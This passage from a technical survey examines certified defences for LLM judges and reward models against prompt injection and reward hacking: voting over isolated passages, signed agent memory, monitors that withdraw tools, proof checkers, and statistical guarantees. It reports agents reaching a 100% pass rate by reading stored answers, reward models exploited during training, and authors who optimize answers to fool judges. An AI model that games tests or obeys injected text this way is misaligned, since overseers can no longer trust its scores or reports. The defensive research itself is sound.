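The closest match is a judge with a cleaning step that rewrites answers before grading. Requiring the step to preserve utility is reasonable, since developers would want honest answers to reach the judge unchanged. Requiring continuity is unreasonable, because a small edit can cause a large change. If the step removes a 200-word passage once its suspicion score reaches a cut-off, one word more or less can decide whether all 200 words stay. The judge's score can also jump, for example when an edit makes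 the judge's reply unparseable.

Smoothing is designed to limit these jumps, so it comes closest to meeting the continuity condition. But it also changes the scores of honest answers, which breaks the utility condition. Evaluators can therefore usually avoid meeting the theorem's conditions, but only by treating some nearly identical answers very differently or grading some honest answers worse. The theorem also doesn't cover arrangements that limit what an injection of any length can affect.

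### Where edits really are limited

The first argument for bounded certificates is that an attacker who can write the whole text can also change a single word. If swapping one synonym can flip a verdict, the evaluator isn't safe against that attacker either. Mangal and colleagues therefore defend bounded robustness as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. They acknowledge the objection that the bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers don't stop at a set number of changes, and also too strong, because real attackers don't always have full control over the input.

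Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that the word "certified" will persuade people to drop other safeguards, making the overall system less secure. They also dispute that the radius measures an attacker's effort, because an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the attack. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. *RS-Del* argues that the radius does reflect effort for malware, where many attacks make small changes one after another, so edit distance grows roughly with the number of rounds. Both positions are reasonable, but the second depends on attackers continuing to make small, successive changes.

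Typing errors fit the bounded model well because there is an honest original, the text the writer meant to type, and the verdict should rarely depend on the errors. Suppose a student mistypes one word in a hundred, independently, in a 300-word essay. The essay then contains at most six mistyped words 97% of the time, and in those cases a certified radius of six would prove that the corrected version gets the same grade, without anyone having to correct it. Random errors are also less harmful than chosen ones, so a certificate against the worst six substitutions is stronger than this case requires.

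In a related case, Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter designed for senders who deliberately misspelled the words that filters look for. Its designers had seen this behaviour in real email, and the filter made practical sense although it still made mistakes. Whether a defence is worth the loss in ordinary accuracy also depends on how common the attack is. In an image-recognition example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model beats the undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time.

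Quoted source text is unusual because the evaluator may have the original. If an answer quotes a contract, software can compute the edit distance between the quotation and the original passage. A developer can certify the verdict for each passage once and reuse the certificate for every quotation within the radius. This would work for scanning errors or changes in punctuation. It would be a mistake for an evaluator that checks whether quotations are accurate, because leaving out "not" is a single edit and should change the verdict.

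Length caps and fixed templates limit what an attacker can write. Suppose a grading system accepts a 500-token report from a trusted source, with a comment of up to 30 tokens from someone else. The calculation for 30 insertions then matches what the attacker can do. But a certificate that covers every possible comment also guarantees that the comment never affects the verdict. That is right for a name or a reference number, though leaving the field out of the judge's input would be simpler. If the comment should affect the score, the developer instead needs a limit on how much it can change the score.

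Bhatt and colleagues recommend standardized formats and bounded lengths because they reduce the number of possible inputs. If few enough inputs remain, edit distance becomes unnecessary. A form with three menus of 20 options each can produce 8,000 texts. Scoring all of them with a deterministic evaluator takes fewer calls than two CERT-ED certificates, which take 5,000 calls each, and gives the exact verdict for everything an attacker could submit.

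## Can the evaluation be arranged so that an injection of any length has limited effect?

A limit on the number of edits doesn't work against injections, because the attacker can make the injected text as long as they like. A developer can instead count the parts of the material that the attacker controls. If a judge reads nine product reviews one at a time and the attacker wrote one of them, the attacker controls one verdict in nine, however long the review is.

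### Votes over separate parts

The system splits the material into n parts, runs the evaluator on each part alone, and returns the verdict with the most votes. Suppose verdict A gets a votes and the runner-up B gets b. An attacker who rewrites c parts can change at most c votes, because the evaluator doesn't see those parts when it judges the others. The worst change moves a vote from A to B, which shortens the lead by two. Afterwards A has at least a − c votes and any other verdict has at most b + c, so A still wins if

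a − b > 2c.

With nine parts, the worst outcomes are:

| Votes for A and B | Lead | One part rewritten | Two parts | Three parts | Parts the result withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1 | 4–5 | 3–6 | 2–7 | 0 |
| 7–2 | 5 | 6–3 | 5–4 | 4–5 | 2 |
| 9–0 | 9 | 8–1 | 7–2 | 6–3 | 4 |

Like a certificate for edits, this also works for material that has already arrived. If the vote is 7–2 and the attacker wrote at most two parts, the result would have been the same whatever those parts contained.

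For numerical scores, the median can replace the vote. Suppose the nine parts score 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9, with a median of 7. If the attacker rewrites two parts, the median stays between 6 and 8, the third and seventh scores. It can't fall below 6 because seven of the scores are at least 6, and at least five of those remain after any two change. The same reasoning gives the upper limit. The scores don't need a fixed range, so this would work for unbounded rewards like those in *Nemotron-Cascade*. An average wouldn't give this protection, because one huge score can raise it by any amount.

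The same inequality applies to tampering with a model's training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a method by Levine and Feizi that splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. Changing k examples affects at most k models. A developer could train reward models on separate shards of preference data, but each would learn from less data, and every score would take one call per shard.

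The parts, like the segments and actions in erase-and-check, need boundaries that the attacker can't move, such as those between messages, files or sources. The developer also needs a reason to believe that the limit c holds, since one person can post nine reviews under nine names. A policy in training writes every part of its own response, so c equals n and the vote provides no guarantee.

### Retrieved passages and agent memory

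The closest certified systems protect models that answer questions, and nobody seems to have tested their design on a reward model or judge. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced the design for retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from passages that a search engine finds. The paper's system, RobustRAG, gets a separate answer from each passage or small group of passages and then combines the answers.

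For multiple-choice questions, the defense takes a vote across the retrieved passages. The attacker in the main experiments adds a passage, which pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top ten. If the attacker adds c passages, the runner-up can gain c votes, but the leader loses none of its votes from the remaining honest passages. The leader's margin among those passages therefore only has to exceed c, rather than the 2c required if each malicious passage could also take a vote from the leader.

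Written answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and gives only the frequent ones to the model for a final reply. The certification program lists every set of keywords that the attacker could get past this filter, generates the reply to each, and reports the lowest score. A judge that returns written feedback would need a similar method.

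These are the results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages, one of which the attacker controls. The first three rows show accuracy on 100 questions each, and the last row shows scores out of 100 for 50 biographies.

| Task | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers to news questions | 61% | 64% | 34% |
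| Short answers to search queries | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The multiple-choice row is the most relevant to evaluators, which also choose from a short list of verdicts. Nearly nine in ten of the correct answers in that row are safe against anything an attacker could write in one passage. The guarantee disappears when the attacker controls five of the ten passages. RobustRAG makes a separate call for each passage, but it takes only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system because each call reads so little text. An LLM judge produces the biography scores, and the proof takes them as given.

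*SMSR* (Sharma, June 2026) adapts the idea to the memory that an AI agent keeps between conversations. A server signs each entry that arrives through the normal route, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. This stops an outsider who writes directly to the database, but not a legitimate user who stores false information, because a signature only proves where an entry came from.

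Against such a user, the system retrieves 20 entries and answers the question five times, each time from a random five of them. This is random masking applied to whole entries instead of words, so the length of an entry doesn't matter. One bad entry has a 25% chance of being in any given run. The chance that it is in at least three of the five is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%,

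which is the certified limit on the attacker's success. In 450 trials, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, and each question took ten model calls instead of one.

The limit rises to 40.2% for two bad entries and 68.4% for three. When there is only one bad entry, more runs lower the limit, and eleven bring it down to 3.4%. But with three, 60% of runs contain at least one bad entry, so extra runs raise the limit.

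The published proof relies on an LLM judge, which labels each of the five answers "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The system then returns the first answer with the most common label. If a malicious answer fools the judge into labelling it "correct", the system may return it. For example, when all five answers are labelled "correct", the system returns the first one, which has a 25% chance of coming from a run with the bad entry. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker might fool the judge, but the 10.4% figure depends on this not happening. The proof also doesn't cover ties, such as two malicious answers, two correct ones and one "neither". An evaluator that returns "pass" or "fail" directly in each run avoids both problems, because the system can count the verdicts without another judge.

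### Arguments that do not come apart

Isolation prevents an injection in one part from affecting the verdict on another, but it also hides the connections between parts. In the earlier proof that two odd numbers have an even sum, the last line is "This is twice a whole number, so it is even." An evaluator can't grade that line without seeing the one before it. Two sections of a report can also contradict each other even though each is sound on its own.

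Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest breaking harder questions into simpler ones, which assumes that a trusted program can divide them correctly. Another option is to put several passages in each group. With one version of RobustRAG, isolating each passage lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on news questions by seven points, and using groups of three removed the loss. But ten passages make only four such groups, so each corrupted group has a larger share of the vote.

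A judge that looks for contradictions could read every pair of parts. Nine parts make 36 pairs. An attacker who controls one part can affect eight pairs, so the winning verdict needs a lead of more than 16 votes. Control of two parts affects 15 pairs and raises the required lead to more than 30, which takes at least 34 of the 36 votes. Control of three parts affects 21 pairs, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. If the judge instead reads each part separately, a unanimous vote can withstand an attacker who controls up to four parts.

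A majority vote is also the wrong rule for a proof, because one false step makes the whole proof wrong. If the steps can be judged separately, the system can require every one to pass. An injection in one step may get that step accepted, but it can't change the verdict on any other step. A proof with more false steps than injected ones is certain to fail, provided the evaluator reliably rejects false steps that contain no injection. But an author who controls the whole proof can put an injection in every false step.

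### Keeping instructions away from data

When the material can't be split, a developer can still limit what an injection can do. A language model receives its instructions and the text it judges as one sequence of tokens, so an attacker's text can work as an instruction. Marking the untrusted text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it may help, but this doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow them.

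A stronger design fixes the plan before the model reads any untrusted text and sends every action through a monitor, a separate program that allows or blocks it. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) formally defines security for such systems. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent leaks if an attacker who sends it the same text in two runs can tell apart two values of its secrets. It is relatively secure if the attacker could also tell those values apart by sending some possibly different text to the reference agent.

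Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The theorem covers any plan and any length of text. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the steps at which the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance. The proof was checked with the proof assistant Isabelle.

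This restriction hinders a judge less than it hinders an email assistant, which may have to send a reply after reading a message. A judge rarely needs tools once it has started reading. Without them, an injection can't make the judge send the hidden reference answers to the attacker or change a stored grade. If the system also starts a fresh session for each essay, an injection in one of thirty essays can affect only that essay's grade.

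### When the verdict itself is at risk

Dongol's second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), deals with what an attacker can make a system do. Relative integrity requires, roughly, that any sequence of actions the agent takes under attack is one the reference agent could also take, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text. Suppose an agent is told to pay an invoice and obeys a note in the invoice to change the payee. This satisfies the definition, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice named that payee in the usual place. Making a second payment would violate it, because the reference agent never does so.

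Relative integrity does not rule out wrong verdicts from a judge whose only action is to return "pass" or "fail". If an injection makes the judge pass a bad essay, relative integrity still holds, because the reference judge could also have returned "pass" for a good essay. This is true even if the injection works every time. The definition limits the kinds of action an attacker can cause, and a wrong verdict is the same kind of action as a right one.

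A stricter property called relative robustness catches some of these cases. Dongol describes a support desk where a model checks whether an email contains the customer's credential, and the system releases the order details if the model accepts the email. Any single release looks normal, because an honest customer could have caused it. But an injection can make one email work for every customer, which no honest email does. Dongol proves that this system is relatively robust exactly when the model accepts no email for two different valid credentials. In recorded runs of an online game, one short input passed 43 such checks across 36 different access codes. Dongol selected these cases, so they don't show how common the failure is.

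The fix is to have the model extract a credential from the email without seeing the correct one, and to have ordinary code compare the two. An injection can still corrupt the extraction, but each email yields only one credential and so can match at most one customer.

The same fix works for graders of short mathematical answers. A model that sees only the response extracts the final answer, and code compares it with the reference. If the extraction is deterministic, no response of any length can be marked correct on two questions with different answers, such as 5/2 and 7/3. An attacker who already knows that the answer is 5/2 gains little from an injection. This doesn't help with essays, because they have no reference value for the code to compare.

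### Checkers that follow no instructions

A proof checker goes further and leaves the language model out altogether. It tests whether each step follows from fixed rules, and no sentence in the text can persuade it to skip one. If the checker is sound, then for a proof P of any length and a formal statement S,

checker accepts P as a proof of S ⇒ S follows from the axioms.

This is a one-sided guarantee against an attacker who writes the whole text.

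The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

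| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had reviewed it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version. |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. |

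The first and third questions concern the specification, which the checker can't judge, so a valid proof of a weaker statement would also pass. Alpöge could not have adjusted this statement to suit the proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article, had already described it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have made a false statement provable.

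The community also guarded against instructions in the text. Lean source files can contain code that runs during compilation, so a malicious file might interfere with a checker on the same machine. The community therefore ran the checkers on an exported copy that contains only the proof and can't run anything. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Nobody had to understand the argument to reach the verdict. Two days after the release, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody understood it yet.

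Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, give a much weaker guarantee. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes. Testing also runs the submitted program, so the program needs an environment where it can't access the expected answers or the test software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that agents in one production system reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true rate was 68%.

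Many tasks need both a mechanical check and a judge. In Wahi's system, a language model improves another model's instructions, and a change takes effect only if it passes the mechanical checks and a judge approves it. An injection of any length that fools the judge therefore can't get a change past those checks, though it may still win approval for a change that passes them but is bad in some other way.

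The checks are only as good as their specification. An early version of the system was supposed to bring a model's ratings of software closer to those of experts. Every component worked as specified, but the system adopted a change that replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model stopped returning ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. The change was accepted because these defaults reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points.

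## Are statistical guarantees about judges of use against an adversary?

Essays still need a judge because proof checkers and hidden reference answers can't grade them. For tasks like this, researchers have developed guarantees about how often a judge is wrong across many cases, rather than about how an edit to one text can change the judge's verdict. Several of these methods compare the judge with people on a sample of labelled cases, then assume that new cases resemble the sample.

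### Accepting only confident verdicts

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge abstain when it is unsure which of two answers people would prefer. The judge returns a verdict f(x) and a confidence c(x), and the system accepts the verdict only if c(x) reaches a threshold λ. The guarantee is

P(f(x) = human preference | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the highest rate of disagreement the developer will tolerate. The threshold comes from a random sample of labelled cases, and an unlucky sample can produce a bad one. The guarantee therefore holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of sample.

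To find λ, a program starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements among the accepted cases and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops when the bound exceeds α and keeps the last threshold that passed. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and a threshold accepts 200 cases with 12 disagreements. The bound is 8.8%, so this threshold passes. A looser one accepts 250 cases with 21 disagreements. The observed rate is 8.4%, but the bound is 11.1%, so the program keeps the stricter threshold.

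The guarantee holds even if confidence is measured poorly, but few verdicts are then accepted. Jung and colleagues found that judges overestimate their agreement with people, so the researchers prompt the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human choices, and average the results. When a judge abstains, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold.

They tested a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 10%:

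| Task | Target agreement | Cases accepted | Accepted verdicts that came from GPT-4 | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of forum posts | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a test set for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena cases and 63.2% of the Auto-J cases.

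Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim for a weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate only on average over calibration samples. They show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the two probabilities. The system accepts the verdict if the average is far enough from one half. A threshold qualifies if

errors ≤ α × (accepted cases) − 1.

In the example, 250 accepted cases allow up to 24 errors, so the looser threshold now passes. With α = 10%, the system accepted 25% to 54% of comparisons on the benchmark MT-Bench, depending on the judge, and 59% to 98% on RewardBench. Average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%.

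The theorem can't hold for every measure of confidence, though. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to which ones. There is about an 11% chance that it is correct on all ten of its most confident calibration cases, and ten correct verdicts are enough for a threshold to qualify. The verdicts accepted under that threshold are still wrong 20% of the time, twice the stated limit. This example doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues' guarantee, because δ explicitly allows for lucky samples.

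### More than two answers, and ratings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the method to judges that pick the best of 5 to 20 answers. They first make a shortlist by conformal prediction, which here uses labelled cases to set the shortlist's length, k. For each labelled case, they record where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. With 99 cases and α = 10%, k is the 90th smallest of these ranks. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in an ordering of all 100 cases. Its preferred answer then has at least a 90% chance of being in the judge's top k.

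The second stage applies Jung and colleagues' threshold procedure within the shortlist, with an error limit of ε. The combined guarantee for accepted cases is

P(judge picks the answer people prefer) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α),

or 81% if both limits are 10%. Multiplying the two requires an extra assumption, that the shortlist misses the preferred answer no more often among accepted cases than among all cases. Li, Zhou and colleagues found support for this in their data, but it doesn't follow from exchangeability. An adversary could violate it with an answer that makes the judge confident and pushes the best answer off the shortlist. Developers could avoid the assumption by counting a missed answer as an error in the second stage and using separate labelled cases to set k.

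With ten answers per question and no abstentions, the largest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people 54% to 60% of the time. The two-stage method accepted 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% target in at least 95% of splits. A one-stage version accepted 50% to 58% and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

Li, Zhou and colleagues say the one-stage failures occur because confidence stops tracking agreement when there are many answers. This explanation is doubtful. The program tests thresholds in a fixed order, so it can end on a bad one only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ. If confidence is uninformative, the program should therefore accept fewer cases, but the guarantee should still hold. The limited size of the test sets could explain some failures, but probably not all, so the one-stage comparison may be implemented incorrectly.

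Conformal prediction can also put an interval around a judge's rating. The simplest version records the gaps between the judge's ratings and people's ratings on 99 cases, then extends each new rating by the 90th smallest gap in both directions. At least 90% of such intervals contain the human rating if the cases are exchangeable. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies conformal intervals to single judges, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) to groups of judges.

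### Limiting the effect of a bias

Abstention leaves some cases without a verdict, and calibration needs human labels. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, avoid both by limiting how far a measured bias can move the scores. Let D be a batch of texts and f(D) the list of the judge's scores. D′ is the same batch after a random change to one response that should not matter, such as new formatting. The judge's sensitivity is

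Δ = √(E‖f(D) − f(D′)‖²),

the root-mean-square change in the scores. The final scores M(D) are bias-bounded if

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ.

To achieve this, the method pulls every score toward a common center, so that only a fraction s of its distance from the center remains, and then adds normally distributed noise. The proof requires

s × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ.

The bound comes from shrinking the scores, although Feuer and colleagues describe the noise as the part that mitigates the bias. Their formula sets a maximum for the noise, not a minimum, because noise uses up part of the tolerance τ. A more sensitive judge is allowed less noise, and scores with no noise also meet the definition. Shrinking can make any judge pass, because at s = 0 every answer gets the same score and bias has no effect.

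If Δ and τ are both 0.5 and δ is 1%, the scores have to shrink to less than 7.1% of their original spread. If they shrink to 5%, the formula allows noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.0042 per score in a batch of 500. Two scores that were 0.1 apart are then 0.005 apart, and noise at that limit reverses their order about 20% of the time.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the adjusted rankings correlated 61% to 99% with the original ones, mostly above 80%. Shrinking all scores by the same factor preserves their order, so the changes in ranking presumably come from noise that isn't necessary for the guarantee.

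The theorem assumes the sensitivity is known, but the program estimates it from a sample of changed batches. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimate could push the failure probability above δ. For one of their two main biases, they check how well a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall score and treat the unexplained part, √(1 − R²), as the sensitivity, without measuring how the judge responds to changes. A judge could have zero sensitivity by this measure and still give a reformatted answer a very different score.

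### Ordinary variation in format and wording

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify classifications against random changes that a reader would ignore. Their certificate uses the margin ρ, the distance between the model's internal representation of a text and the boundary where its answer would become wrong. Random changes to the text shift the margin by an average of μ, with variance v. If ρ + μ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

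P(wrong answer on a random variant) ≤ v/(ρ + μ)².

A text gets a certificate if this bound is at most 10%, which requires the average margin to be at least 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Once the program has measured the variation, each text takes only one model run, compared with thousands for smoothing.

They tested three models on tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story. The format changes altered labels and separators, while the text changes added typos, markup or invisible characters. They also tried a correction that subtracts the average shift from the model's output scores. These are the average shares of texts certified, without and with the correction:

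| Model | Format changes | Text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9%, 17.4% | 20.7%, 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9%, 36.4% | 8.8%, 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4%, 55.7% | 32.4%, 63.8% |

The correction usually lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. On random variants of certified texts, accuracy was at least 91.9% in every task, so testing supported the certificates. However, the program estimates the size of the shifts from sampled variants and needs the correct label to calculate the margin. For new texts from the same source, the average guaranteed accuracy on random variants is much lower, between 4.6% and 42.8% with the correction.

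### What an optimizing author can do

A 10% failure rate is far less reassuring when an attacker chooses the variant. An author who can try variants on the judge, as in the test set attack described earlier, needs ten attempts on average to find one that gets the wrong verdict. The defence probability calculated for SmoothLLM has the same weakness because it also assumes that the attacker does not adapt.

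Bias-bounded scores can fail in the same way. Suppose one of a thousand equally likely phrasings moves an answer's score from 1 to 10, and the others have no effect. A random change produces that phrasing 0.1% of the time, which is below a δ of 1%, so the scores satisfy the definition without any adjustment. But an author who knows the phrasing can use it every time. Feuer and colleagues write that their guarantee is not a worst-case one, and that it covers biases an adversary discovers only if the average effect of those biases is no larger than that of the measured ones.

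Even when all its assumptions hold, selective evaluation limits the error rate only across all accepted verdicts, not for any one author. Suppose the limit is 10% and a judge accepts 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them on answers by one dishonest author. The guarantee would still hold if all 50 were wrong, along with 50 of the other 950, because the overall error rate would be 10%.

An author who optimizes answers against the judge also breaks exchangeability. Suppose the judge confidently approves 2% of bad answers, and the author writes 100 bad answers, tests each on a copy of the judge and submits the one that scores best. If the drafts are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge confidently approves at least one. The error rate on a labelled sample of ordinary answers doesn't apply to an answer selected as the best of 100. Letting the judge abstain when it is unsure doesn't help, because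 the author selects answers that the judge is confident about. Labelling new cases would restore the guarantee only until the author adapted again.

Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that strategic behaviour by models may weaken their guarantee. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, calibrating on some chatbots' answers and testing on others'. Their method still met every target in more than 90% of splits, though at the 85% agreement target it accepted 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%. This is good evidence that the method carries over to unfamiliar chatbots, but neither paper tests answers optimized against the judges.

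### Where the guarantees still help

Accidental variation fits the assumptions because nobody is searching for the variant that fails. It can also do serious damage. In the worst case Zhou and colleagues report, Llama-3.1-8B lost 62% of its accuracy on a question-answering task when the format changed. A developer who collects texts through several websites could use Zhou and colleagues' certificates to find the verdicts that depend on layout. Feuer and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is useful even without their adjustment, because a lead smaller than the usual effect of reformatting is weak evidence that one answer is better.

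Audits by random sample work even against an adversary, as long as the texts are final before anyone draws the sample. Suppose a judge has accepted 10,000 answers, and people check 300 of them at random and find six wrong verdicts. At 95% confidence, the error rate in the whole batch is at most 3.9%. This bound holds however the adversary wrote the answers, because the auditor chooses the sample at random. It covers only that batch, and it holds only if the checkers aren't fooled too. It also does little to rule out rare disasters, since a single dangerous answer among the 10,000 has only a 3% chance of being in the sample.

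Confidence scores can help decide which cases to send to people. In Jung and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with each other less on the cases where the judges abstained (81.5%) than on the cases the judges decided (90.2%). *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give each text a set of plausible scores. For 13 of 16 combinations of judge and criterion, errors were consistently larger when the sets were larger. The size of the sets depended more on the criterion than on the judge, so it may make sense to have people do all the grading on some criteria.

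If people reviewed only the uncertain cases, they would miss an author who has learned to make the judge confident. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the confident verdicts. If they read 5% of these, they have a 92% chance of reading at least one of an author's 50 misleading answers.

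## What can be guaranteed about a model trained on an imperfect reward?

A policy in training learns from every score it gets, so a guarantee about individual verdicts doesn't determine how good the finished model will be. Developers would rather know that raising the reward model's score also raises true quality, or at least doesn't lower it. Several methods from 2026 give partial guarantees of this kind by limiting the damage from errors in the reward. None of these guarantees is expressed as a number of edits to the text.

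### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that the policy raises the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, the small language model Pythia 1B, to summarize forum posts. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained a smaller reward model on its preferences. The policy then learned from the smaller model. At the best point in training, the larger model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 55.8% of the time. By the end this had fallen to 21.0%, although the smaller model's scores had kept rising. One of the final summaries begins "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl".

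*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the policy to end up worse than a reference policy. The Pythia run doesn't meet this definition when judged by win rate, because the model started at 15.7% and didn't finish below that.

The same thing happens without any training in best-of-n selection, where a system draws n answers from a base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the true reward can fall short of a good policy's by an amount that grows as √(n × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's ordinary answers. A larger n brings in more rare answers, and the reward model can be badly wrong about those even when ε² is small.

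### Certifying the direction of an update

In Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*. The advantage of answer j, written A_j, is its score minus the group's average. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, so they calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip each advantage's sign.

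The reward model ends in a linear layer, r = w·h + c, where h is the last hidden state. Let h̄ be the average of h over the group. Changing the weights from w to w + v changes the advantage by v·(h_j − h̄), which is at most ‖v‖ × ‖h_j − h̄‖. The sign therefore cannot flip while ‖v‖ is below

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This is the certified radius. The update then replaces each advantage with the least favourable value it could take if the weights moved by up to ε_w:

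new advantage = (1 − ε_w/Δ_j) × A_j.

Suppose an ordinary answer and an unusual one both have an advantage of 1, but the ordinary answer lies 0.5 from the group's average hidden state and the unusual one lies 4 away. Their radii are 2 and 0.25. With ε_w = 0.5, the ordinary answer's advantage falls to 0.75 and the unusual answer's falls to −1, so training now makes the unusual answer less likely.

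The certificate would protect training if the developer knew that the right weights lay within ε_w of the current ones, but the method doesn't establish this. Ono and colleagues set ε_w so that a fixed share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, has a smaller radius and changes sign, even if the reward model is perfect. They chose the share by checking results against the larger reward model, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. Pythia 1B's final win rate was 20.3% with a share of 10% and 60.0% with 40%.

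These are the final win rates against reference answers. The two tasks are summarizing forum posts and following instructions from AlpacaFarm, a standard benchmark.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Best of three other defences | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
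| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO takes almost no extra time. A judge from an unrelated model family also preferred summaries from Pythia 1B trained with it to those from ordinary training. The method still needs the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when that penalty was very small.

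Much of the improvement seems to come from giving less weight to answers with small advantages. A version that weighted answers only by the size of their advantage, ignoring h, reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B. This is a little worrying, because an answer that the reward model wrongly scores very high also has a large advantage, and so a large weight.

The radius concerns errors in the reward model's weights. Editing a word of the answer instead changes h_j, by an amount that the method doesn't bound. To test whether the radius predicts robustness more widely, Ono and colleagues added random noise to all the reward model's weights and measured how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation with the radius was 0.72, and it was 0.67 when they added noise to the vectors for the input words. The radius is thus a fair guide to which signs are fragile, but it can overstate the whole model's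 robustness because, to a first approximation, the radius for the last layer is at least as large as the radius for all the weights together.

### Adding noise before selection

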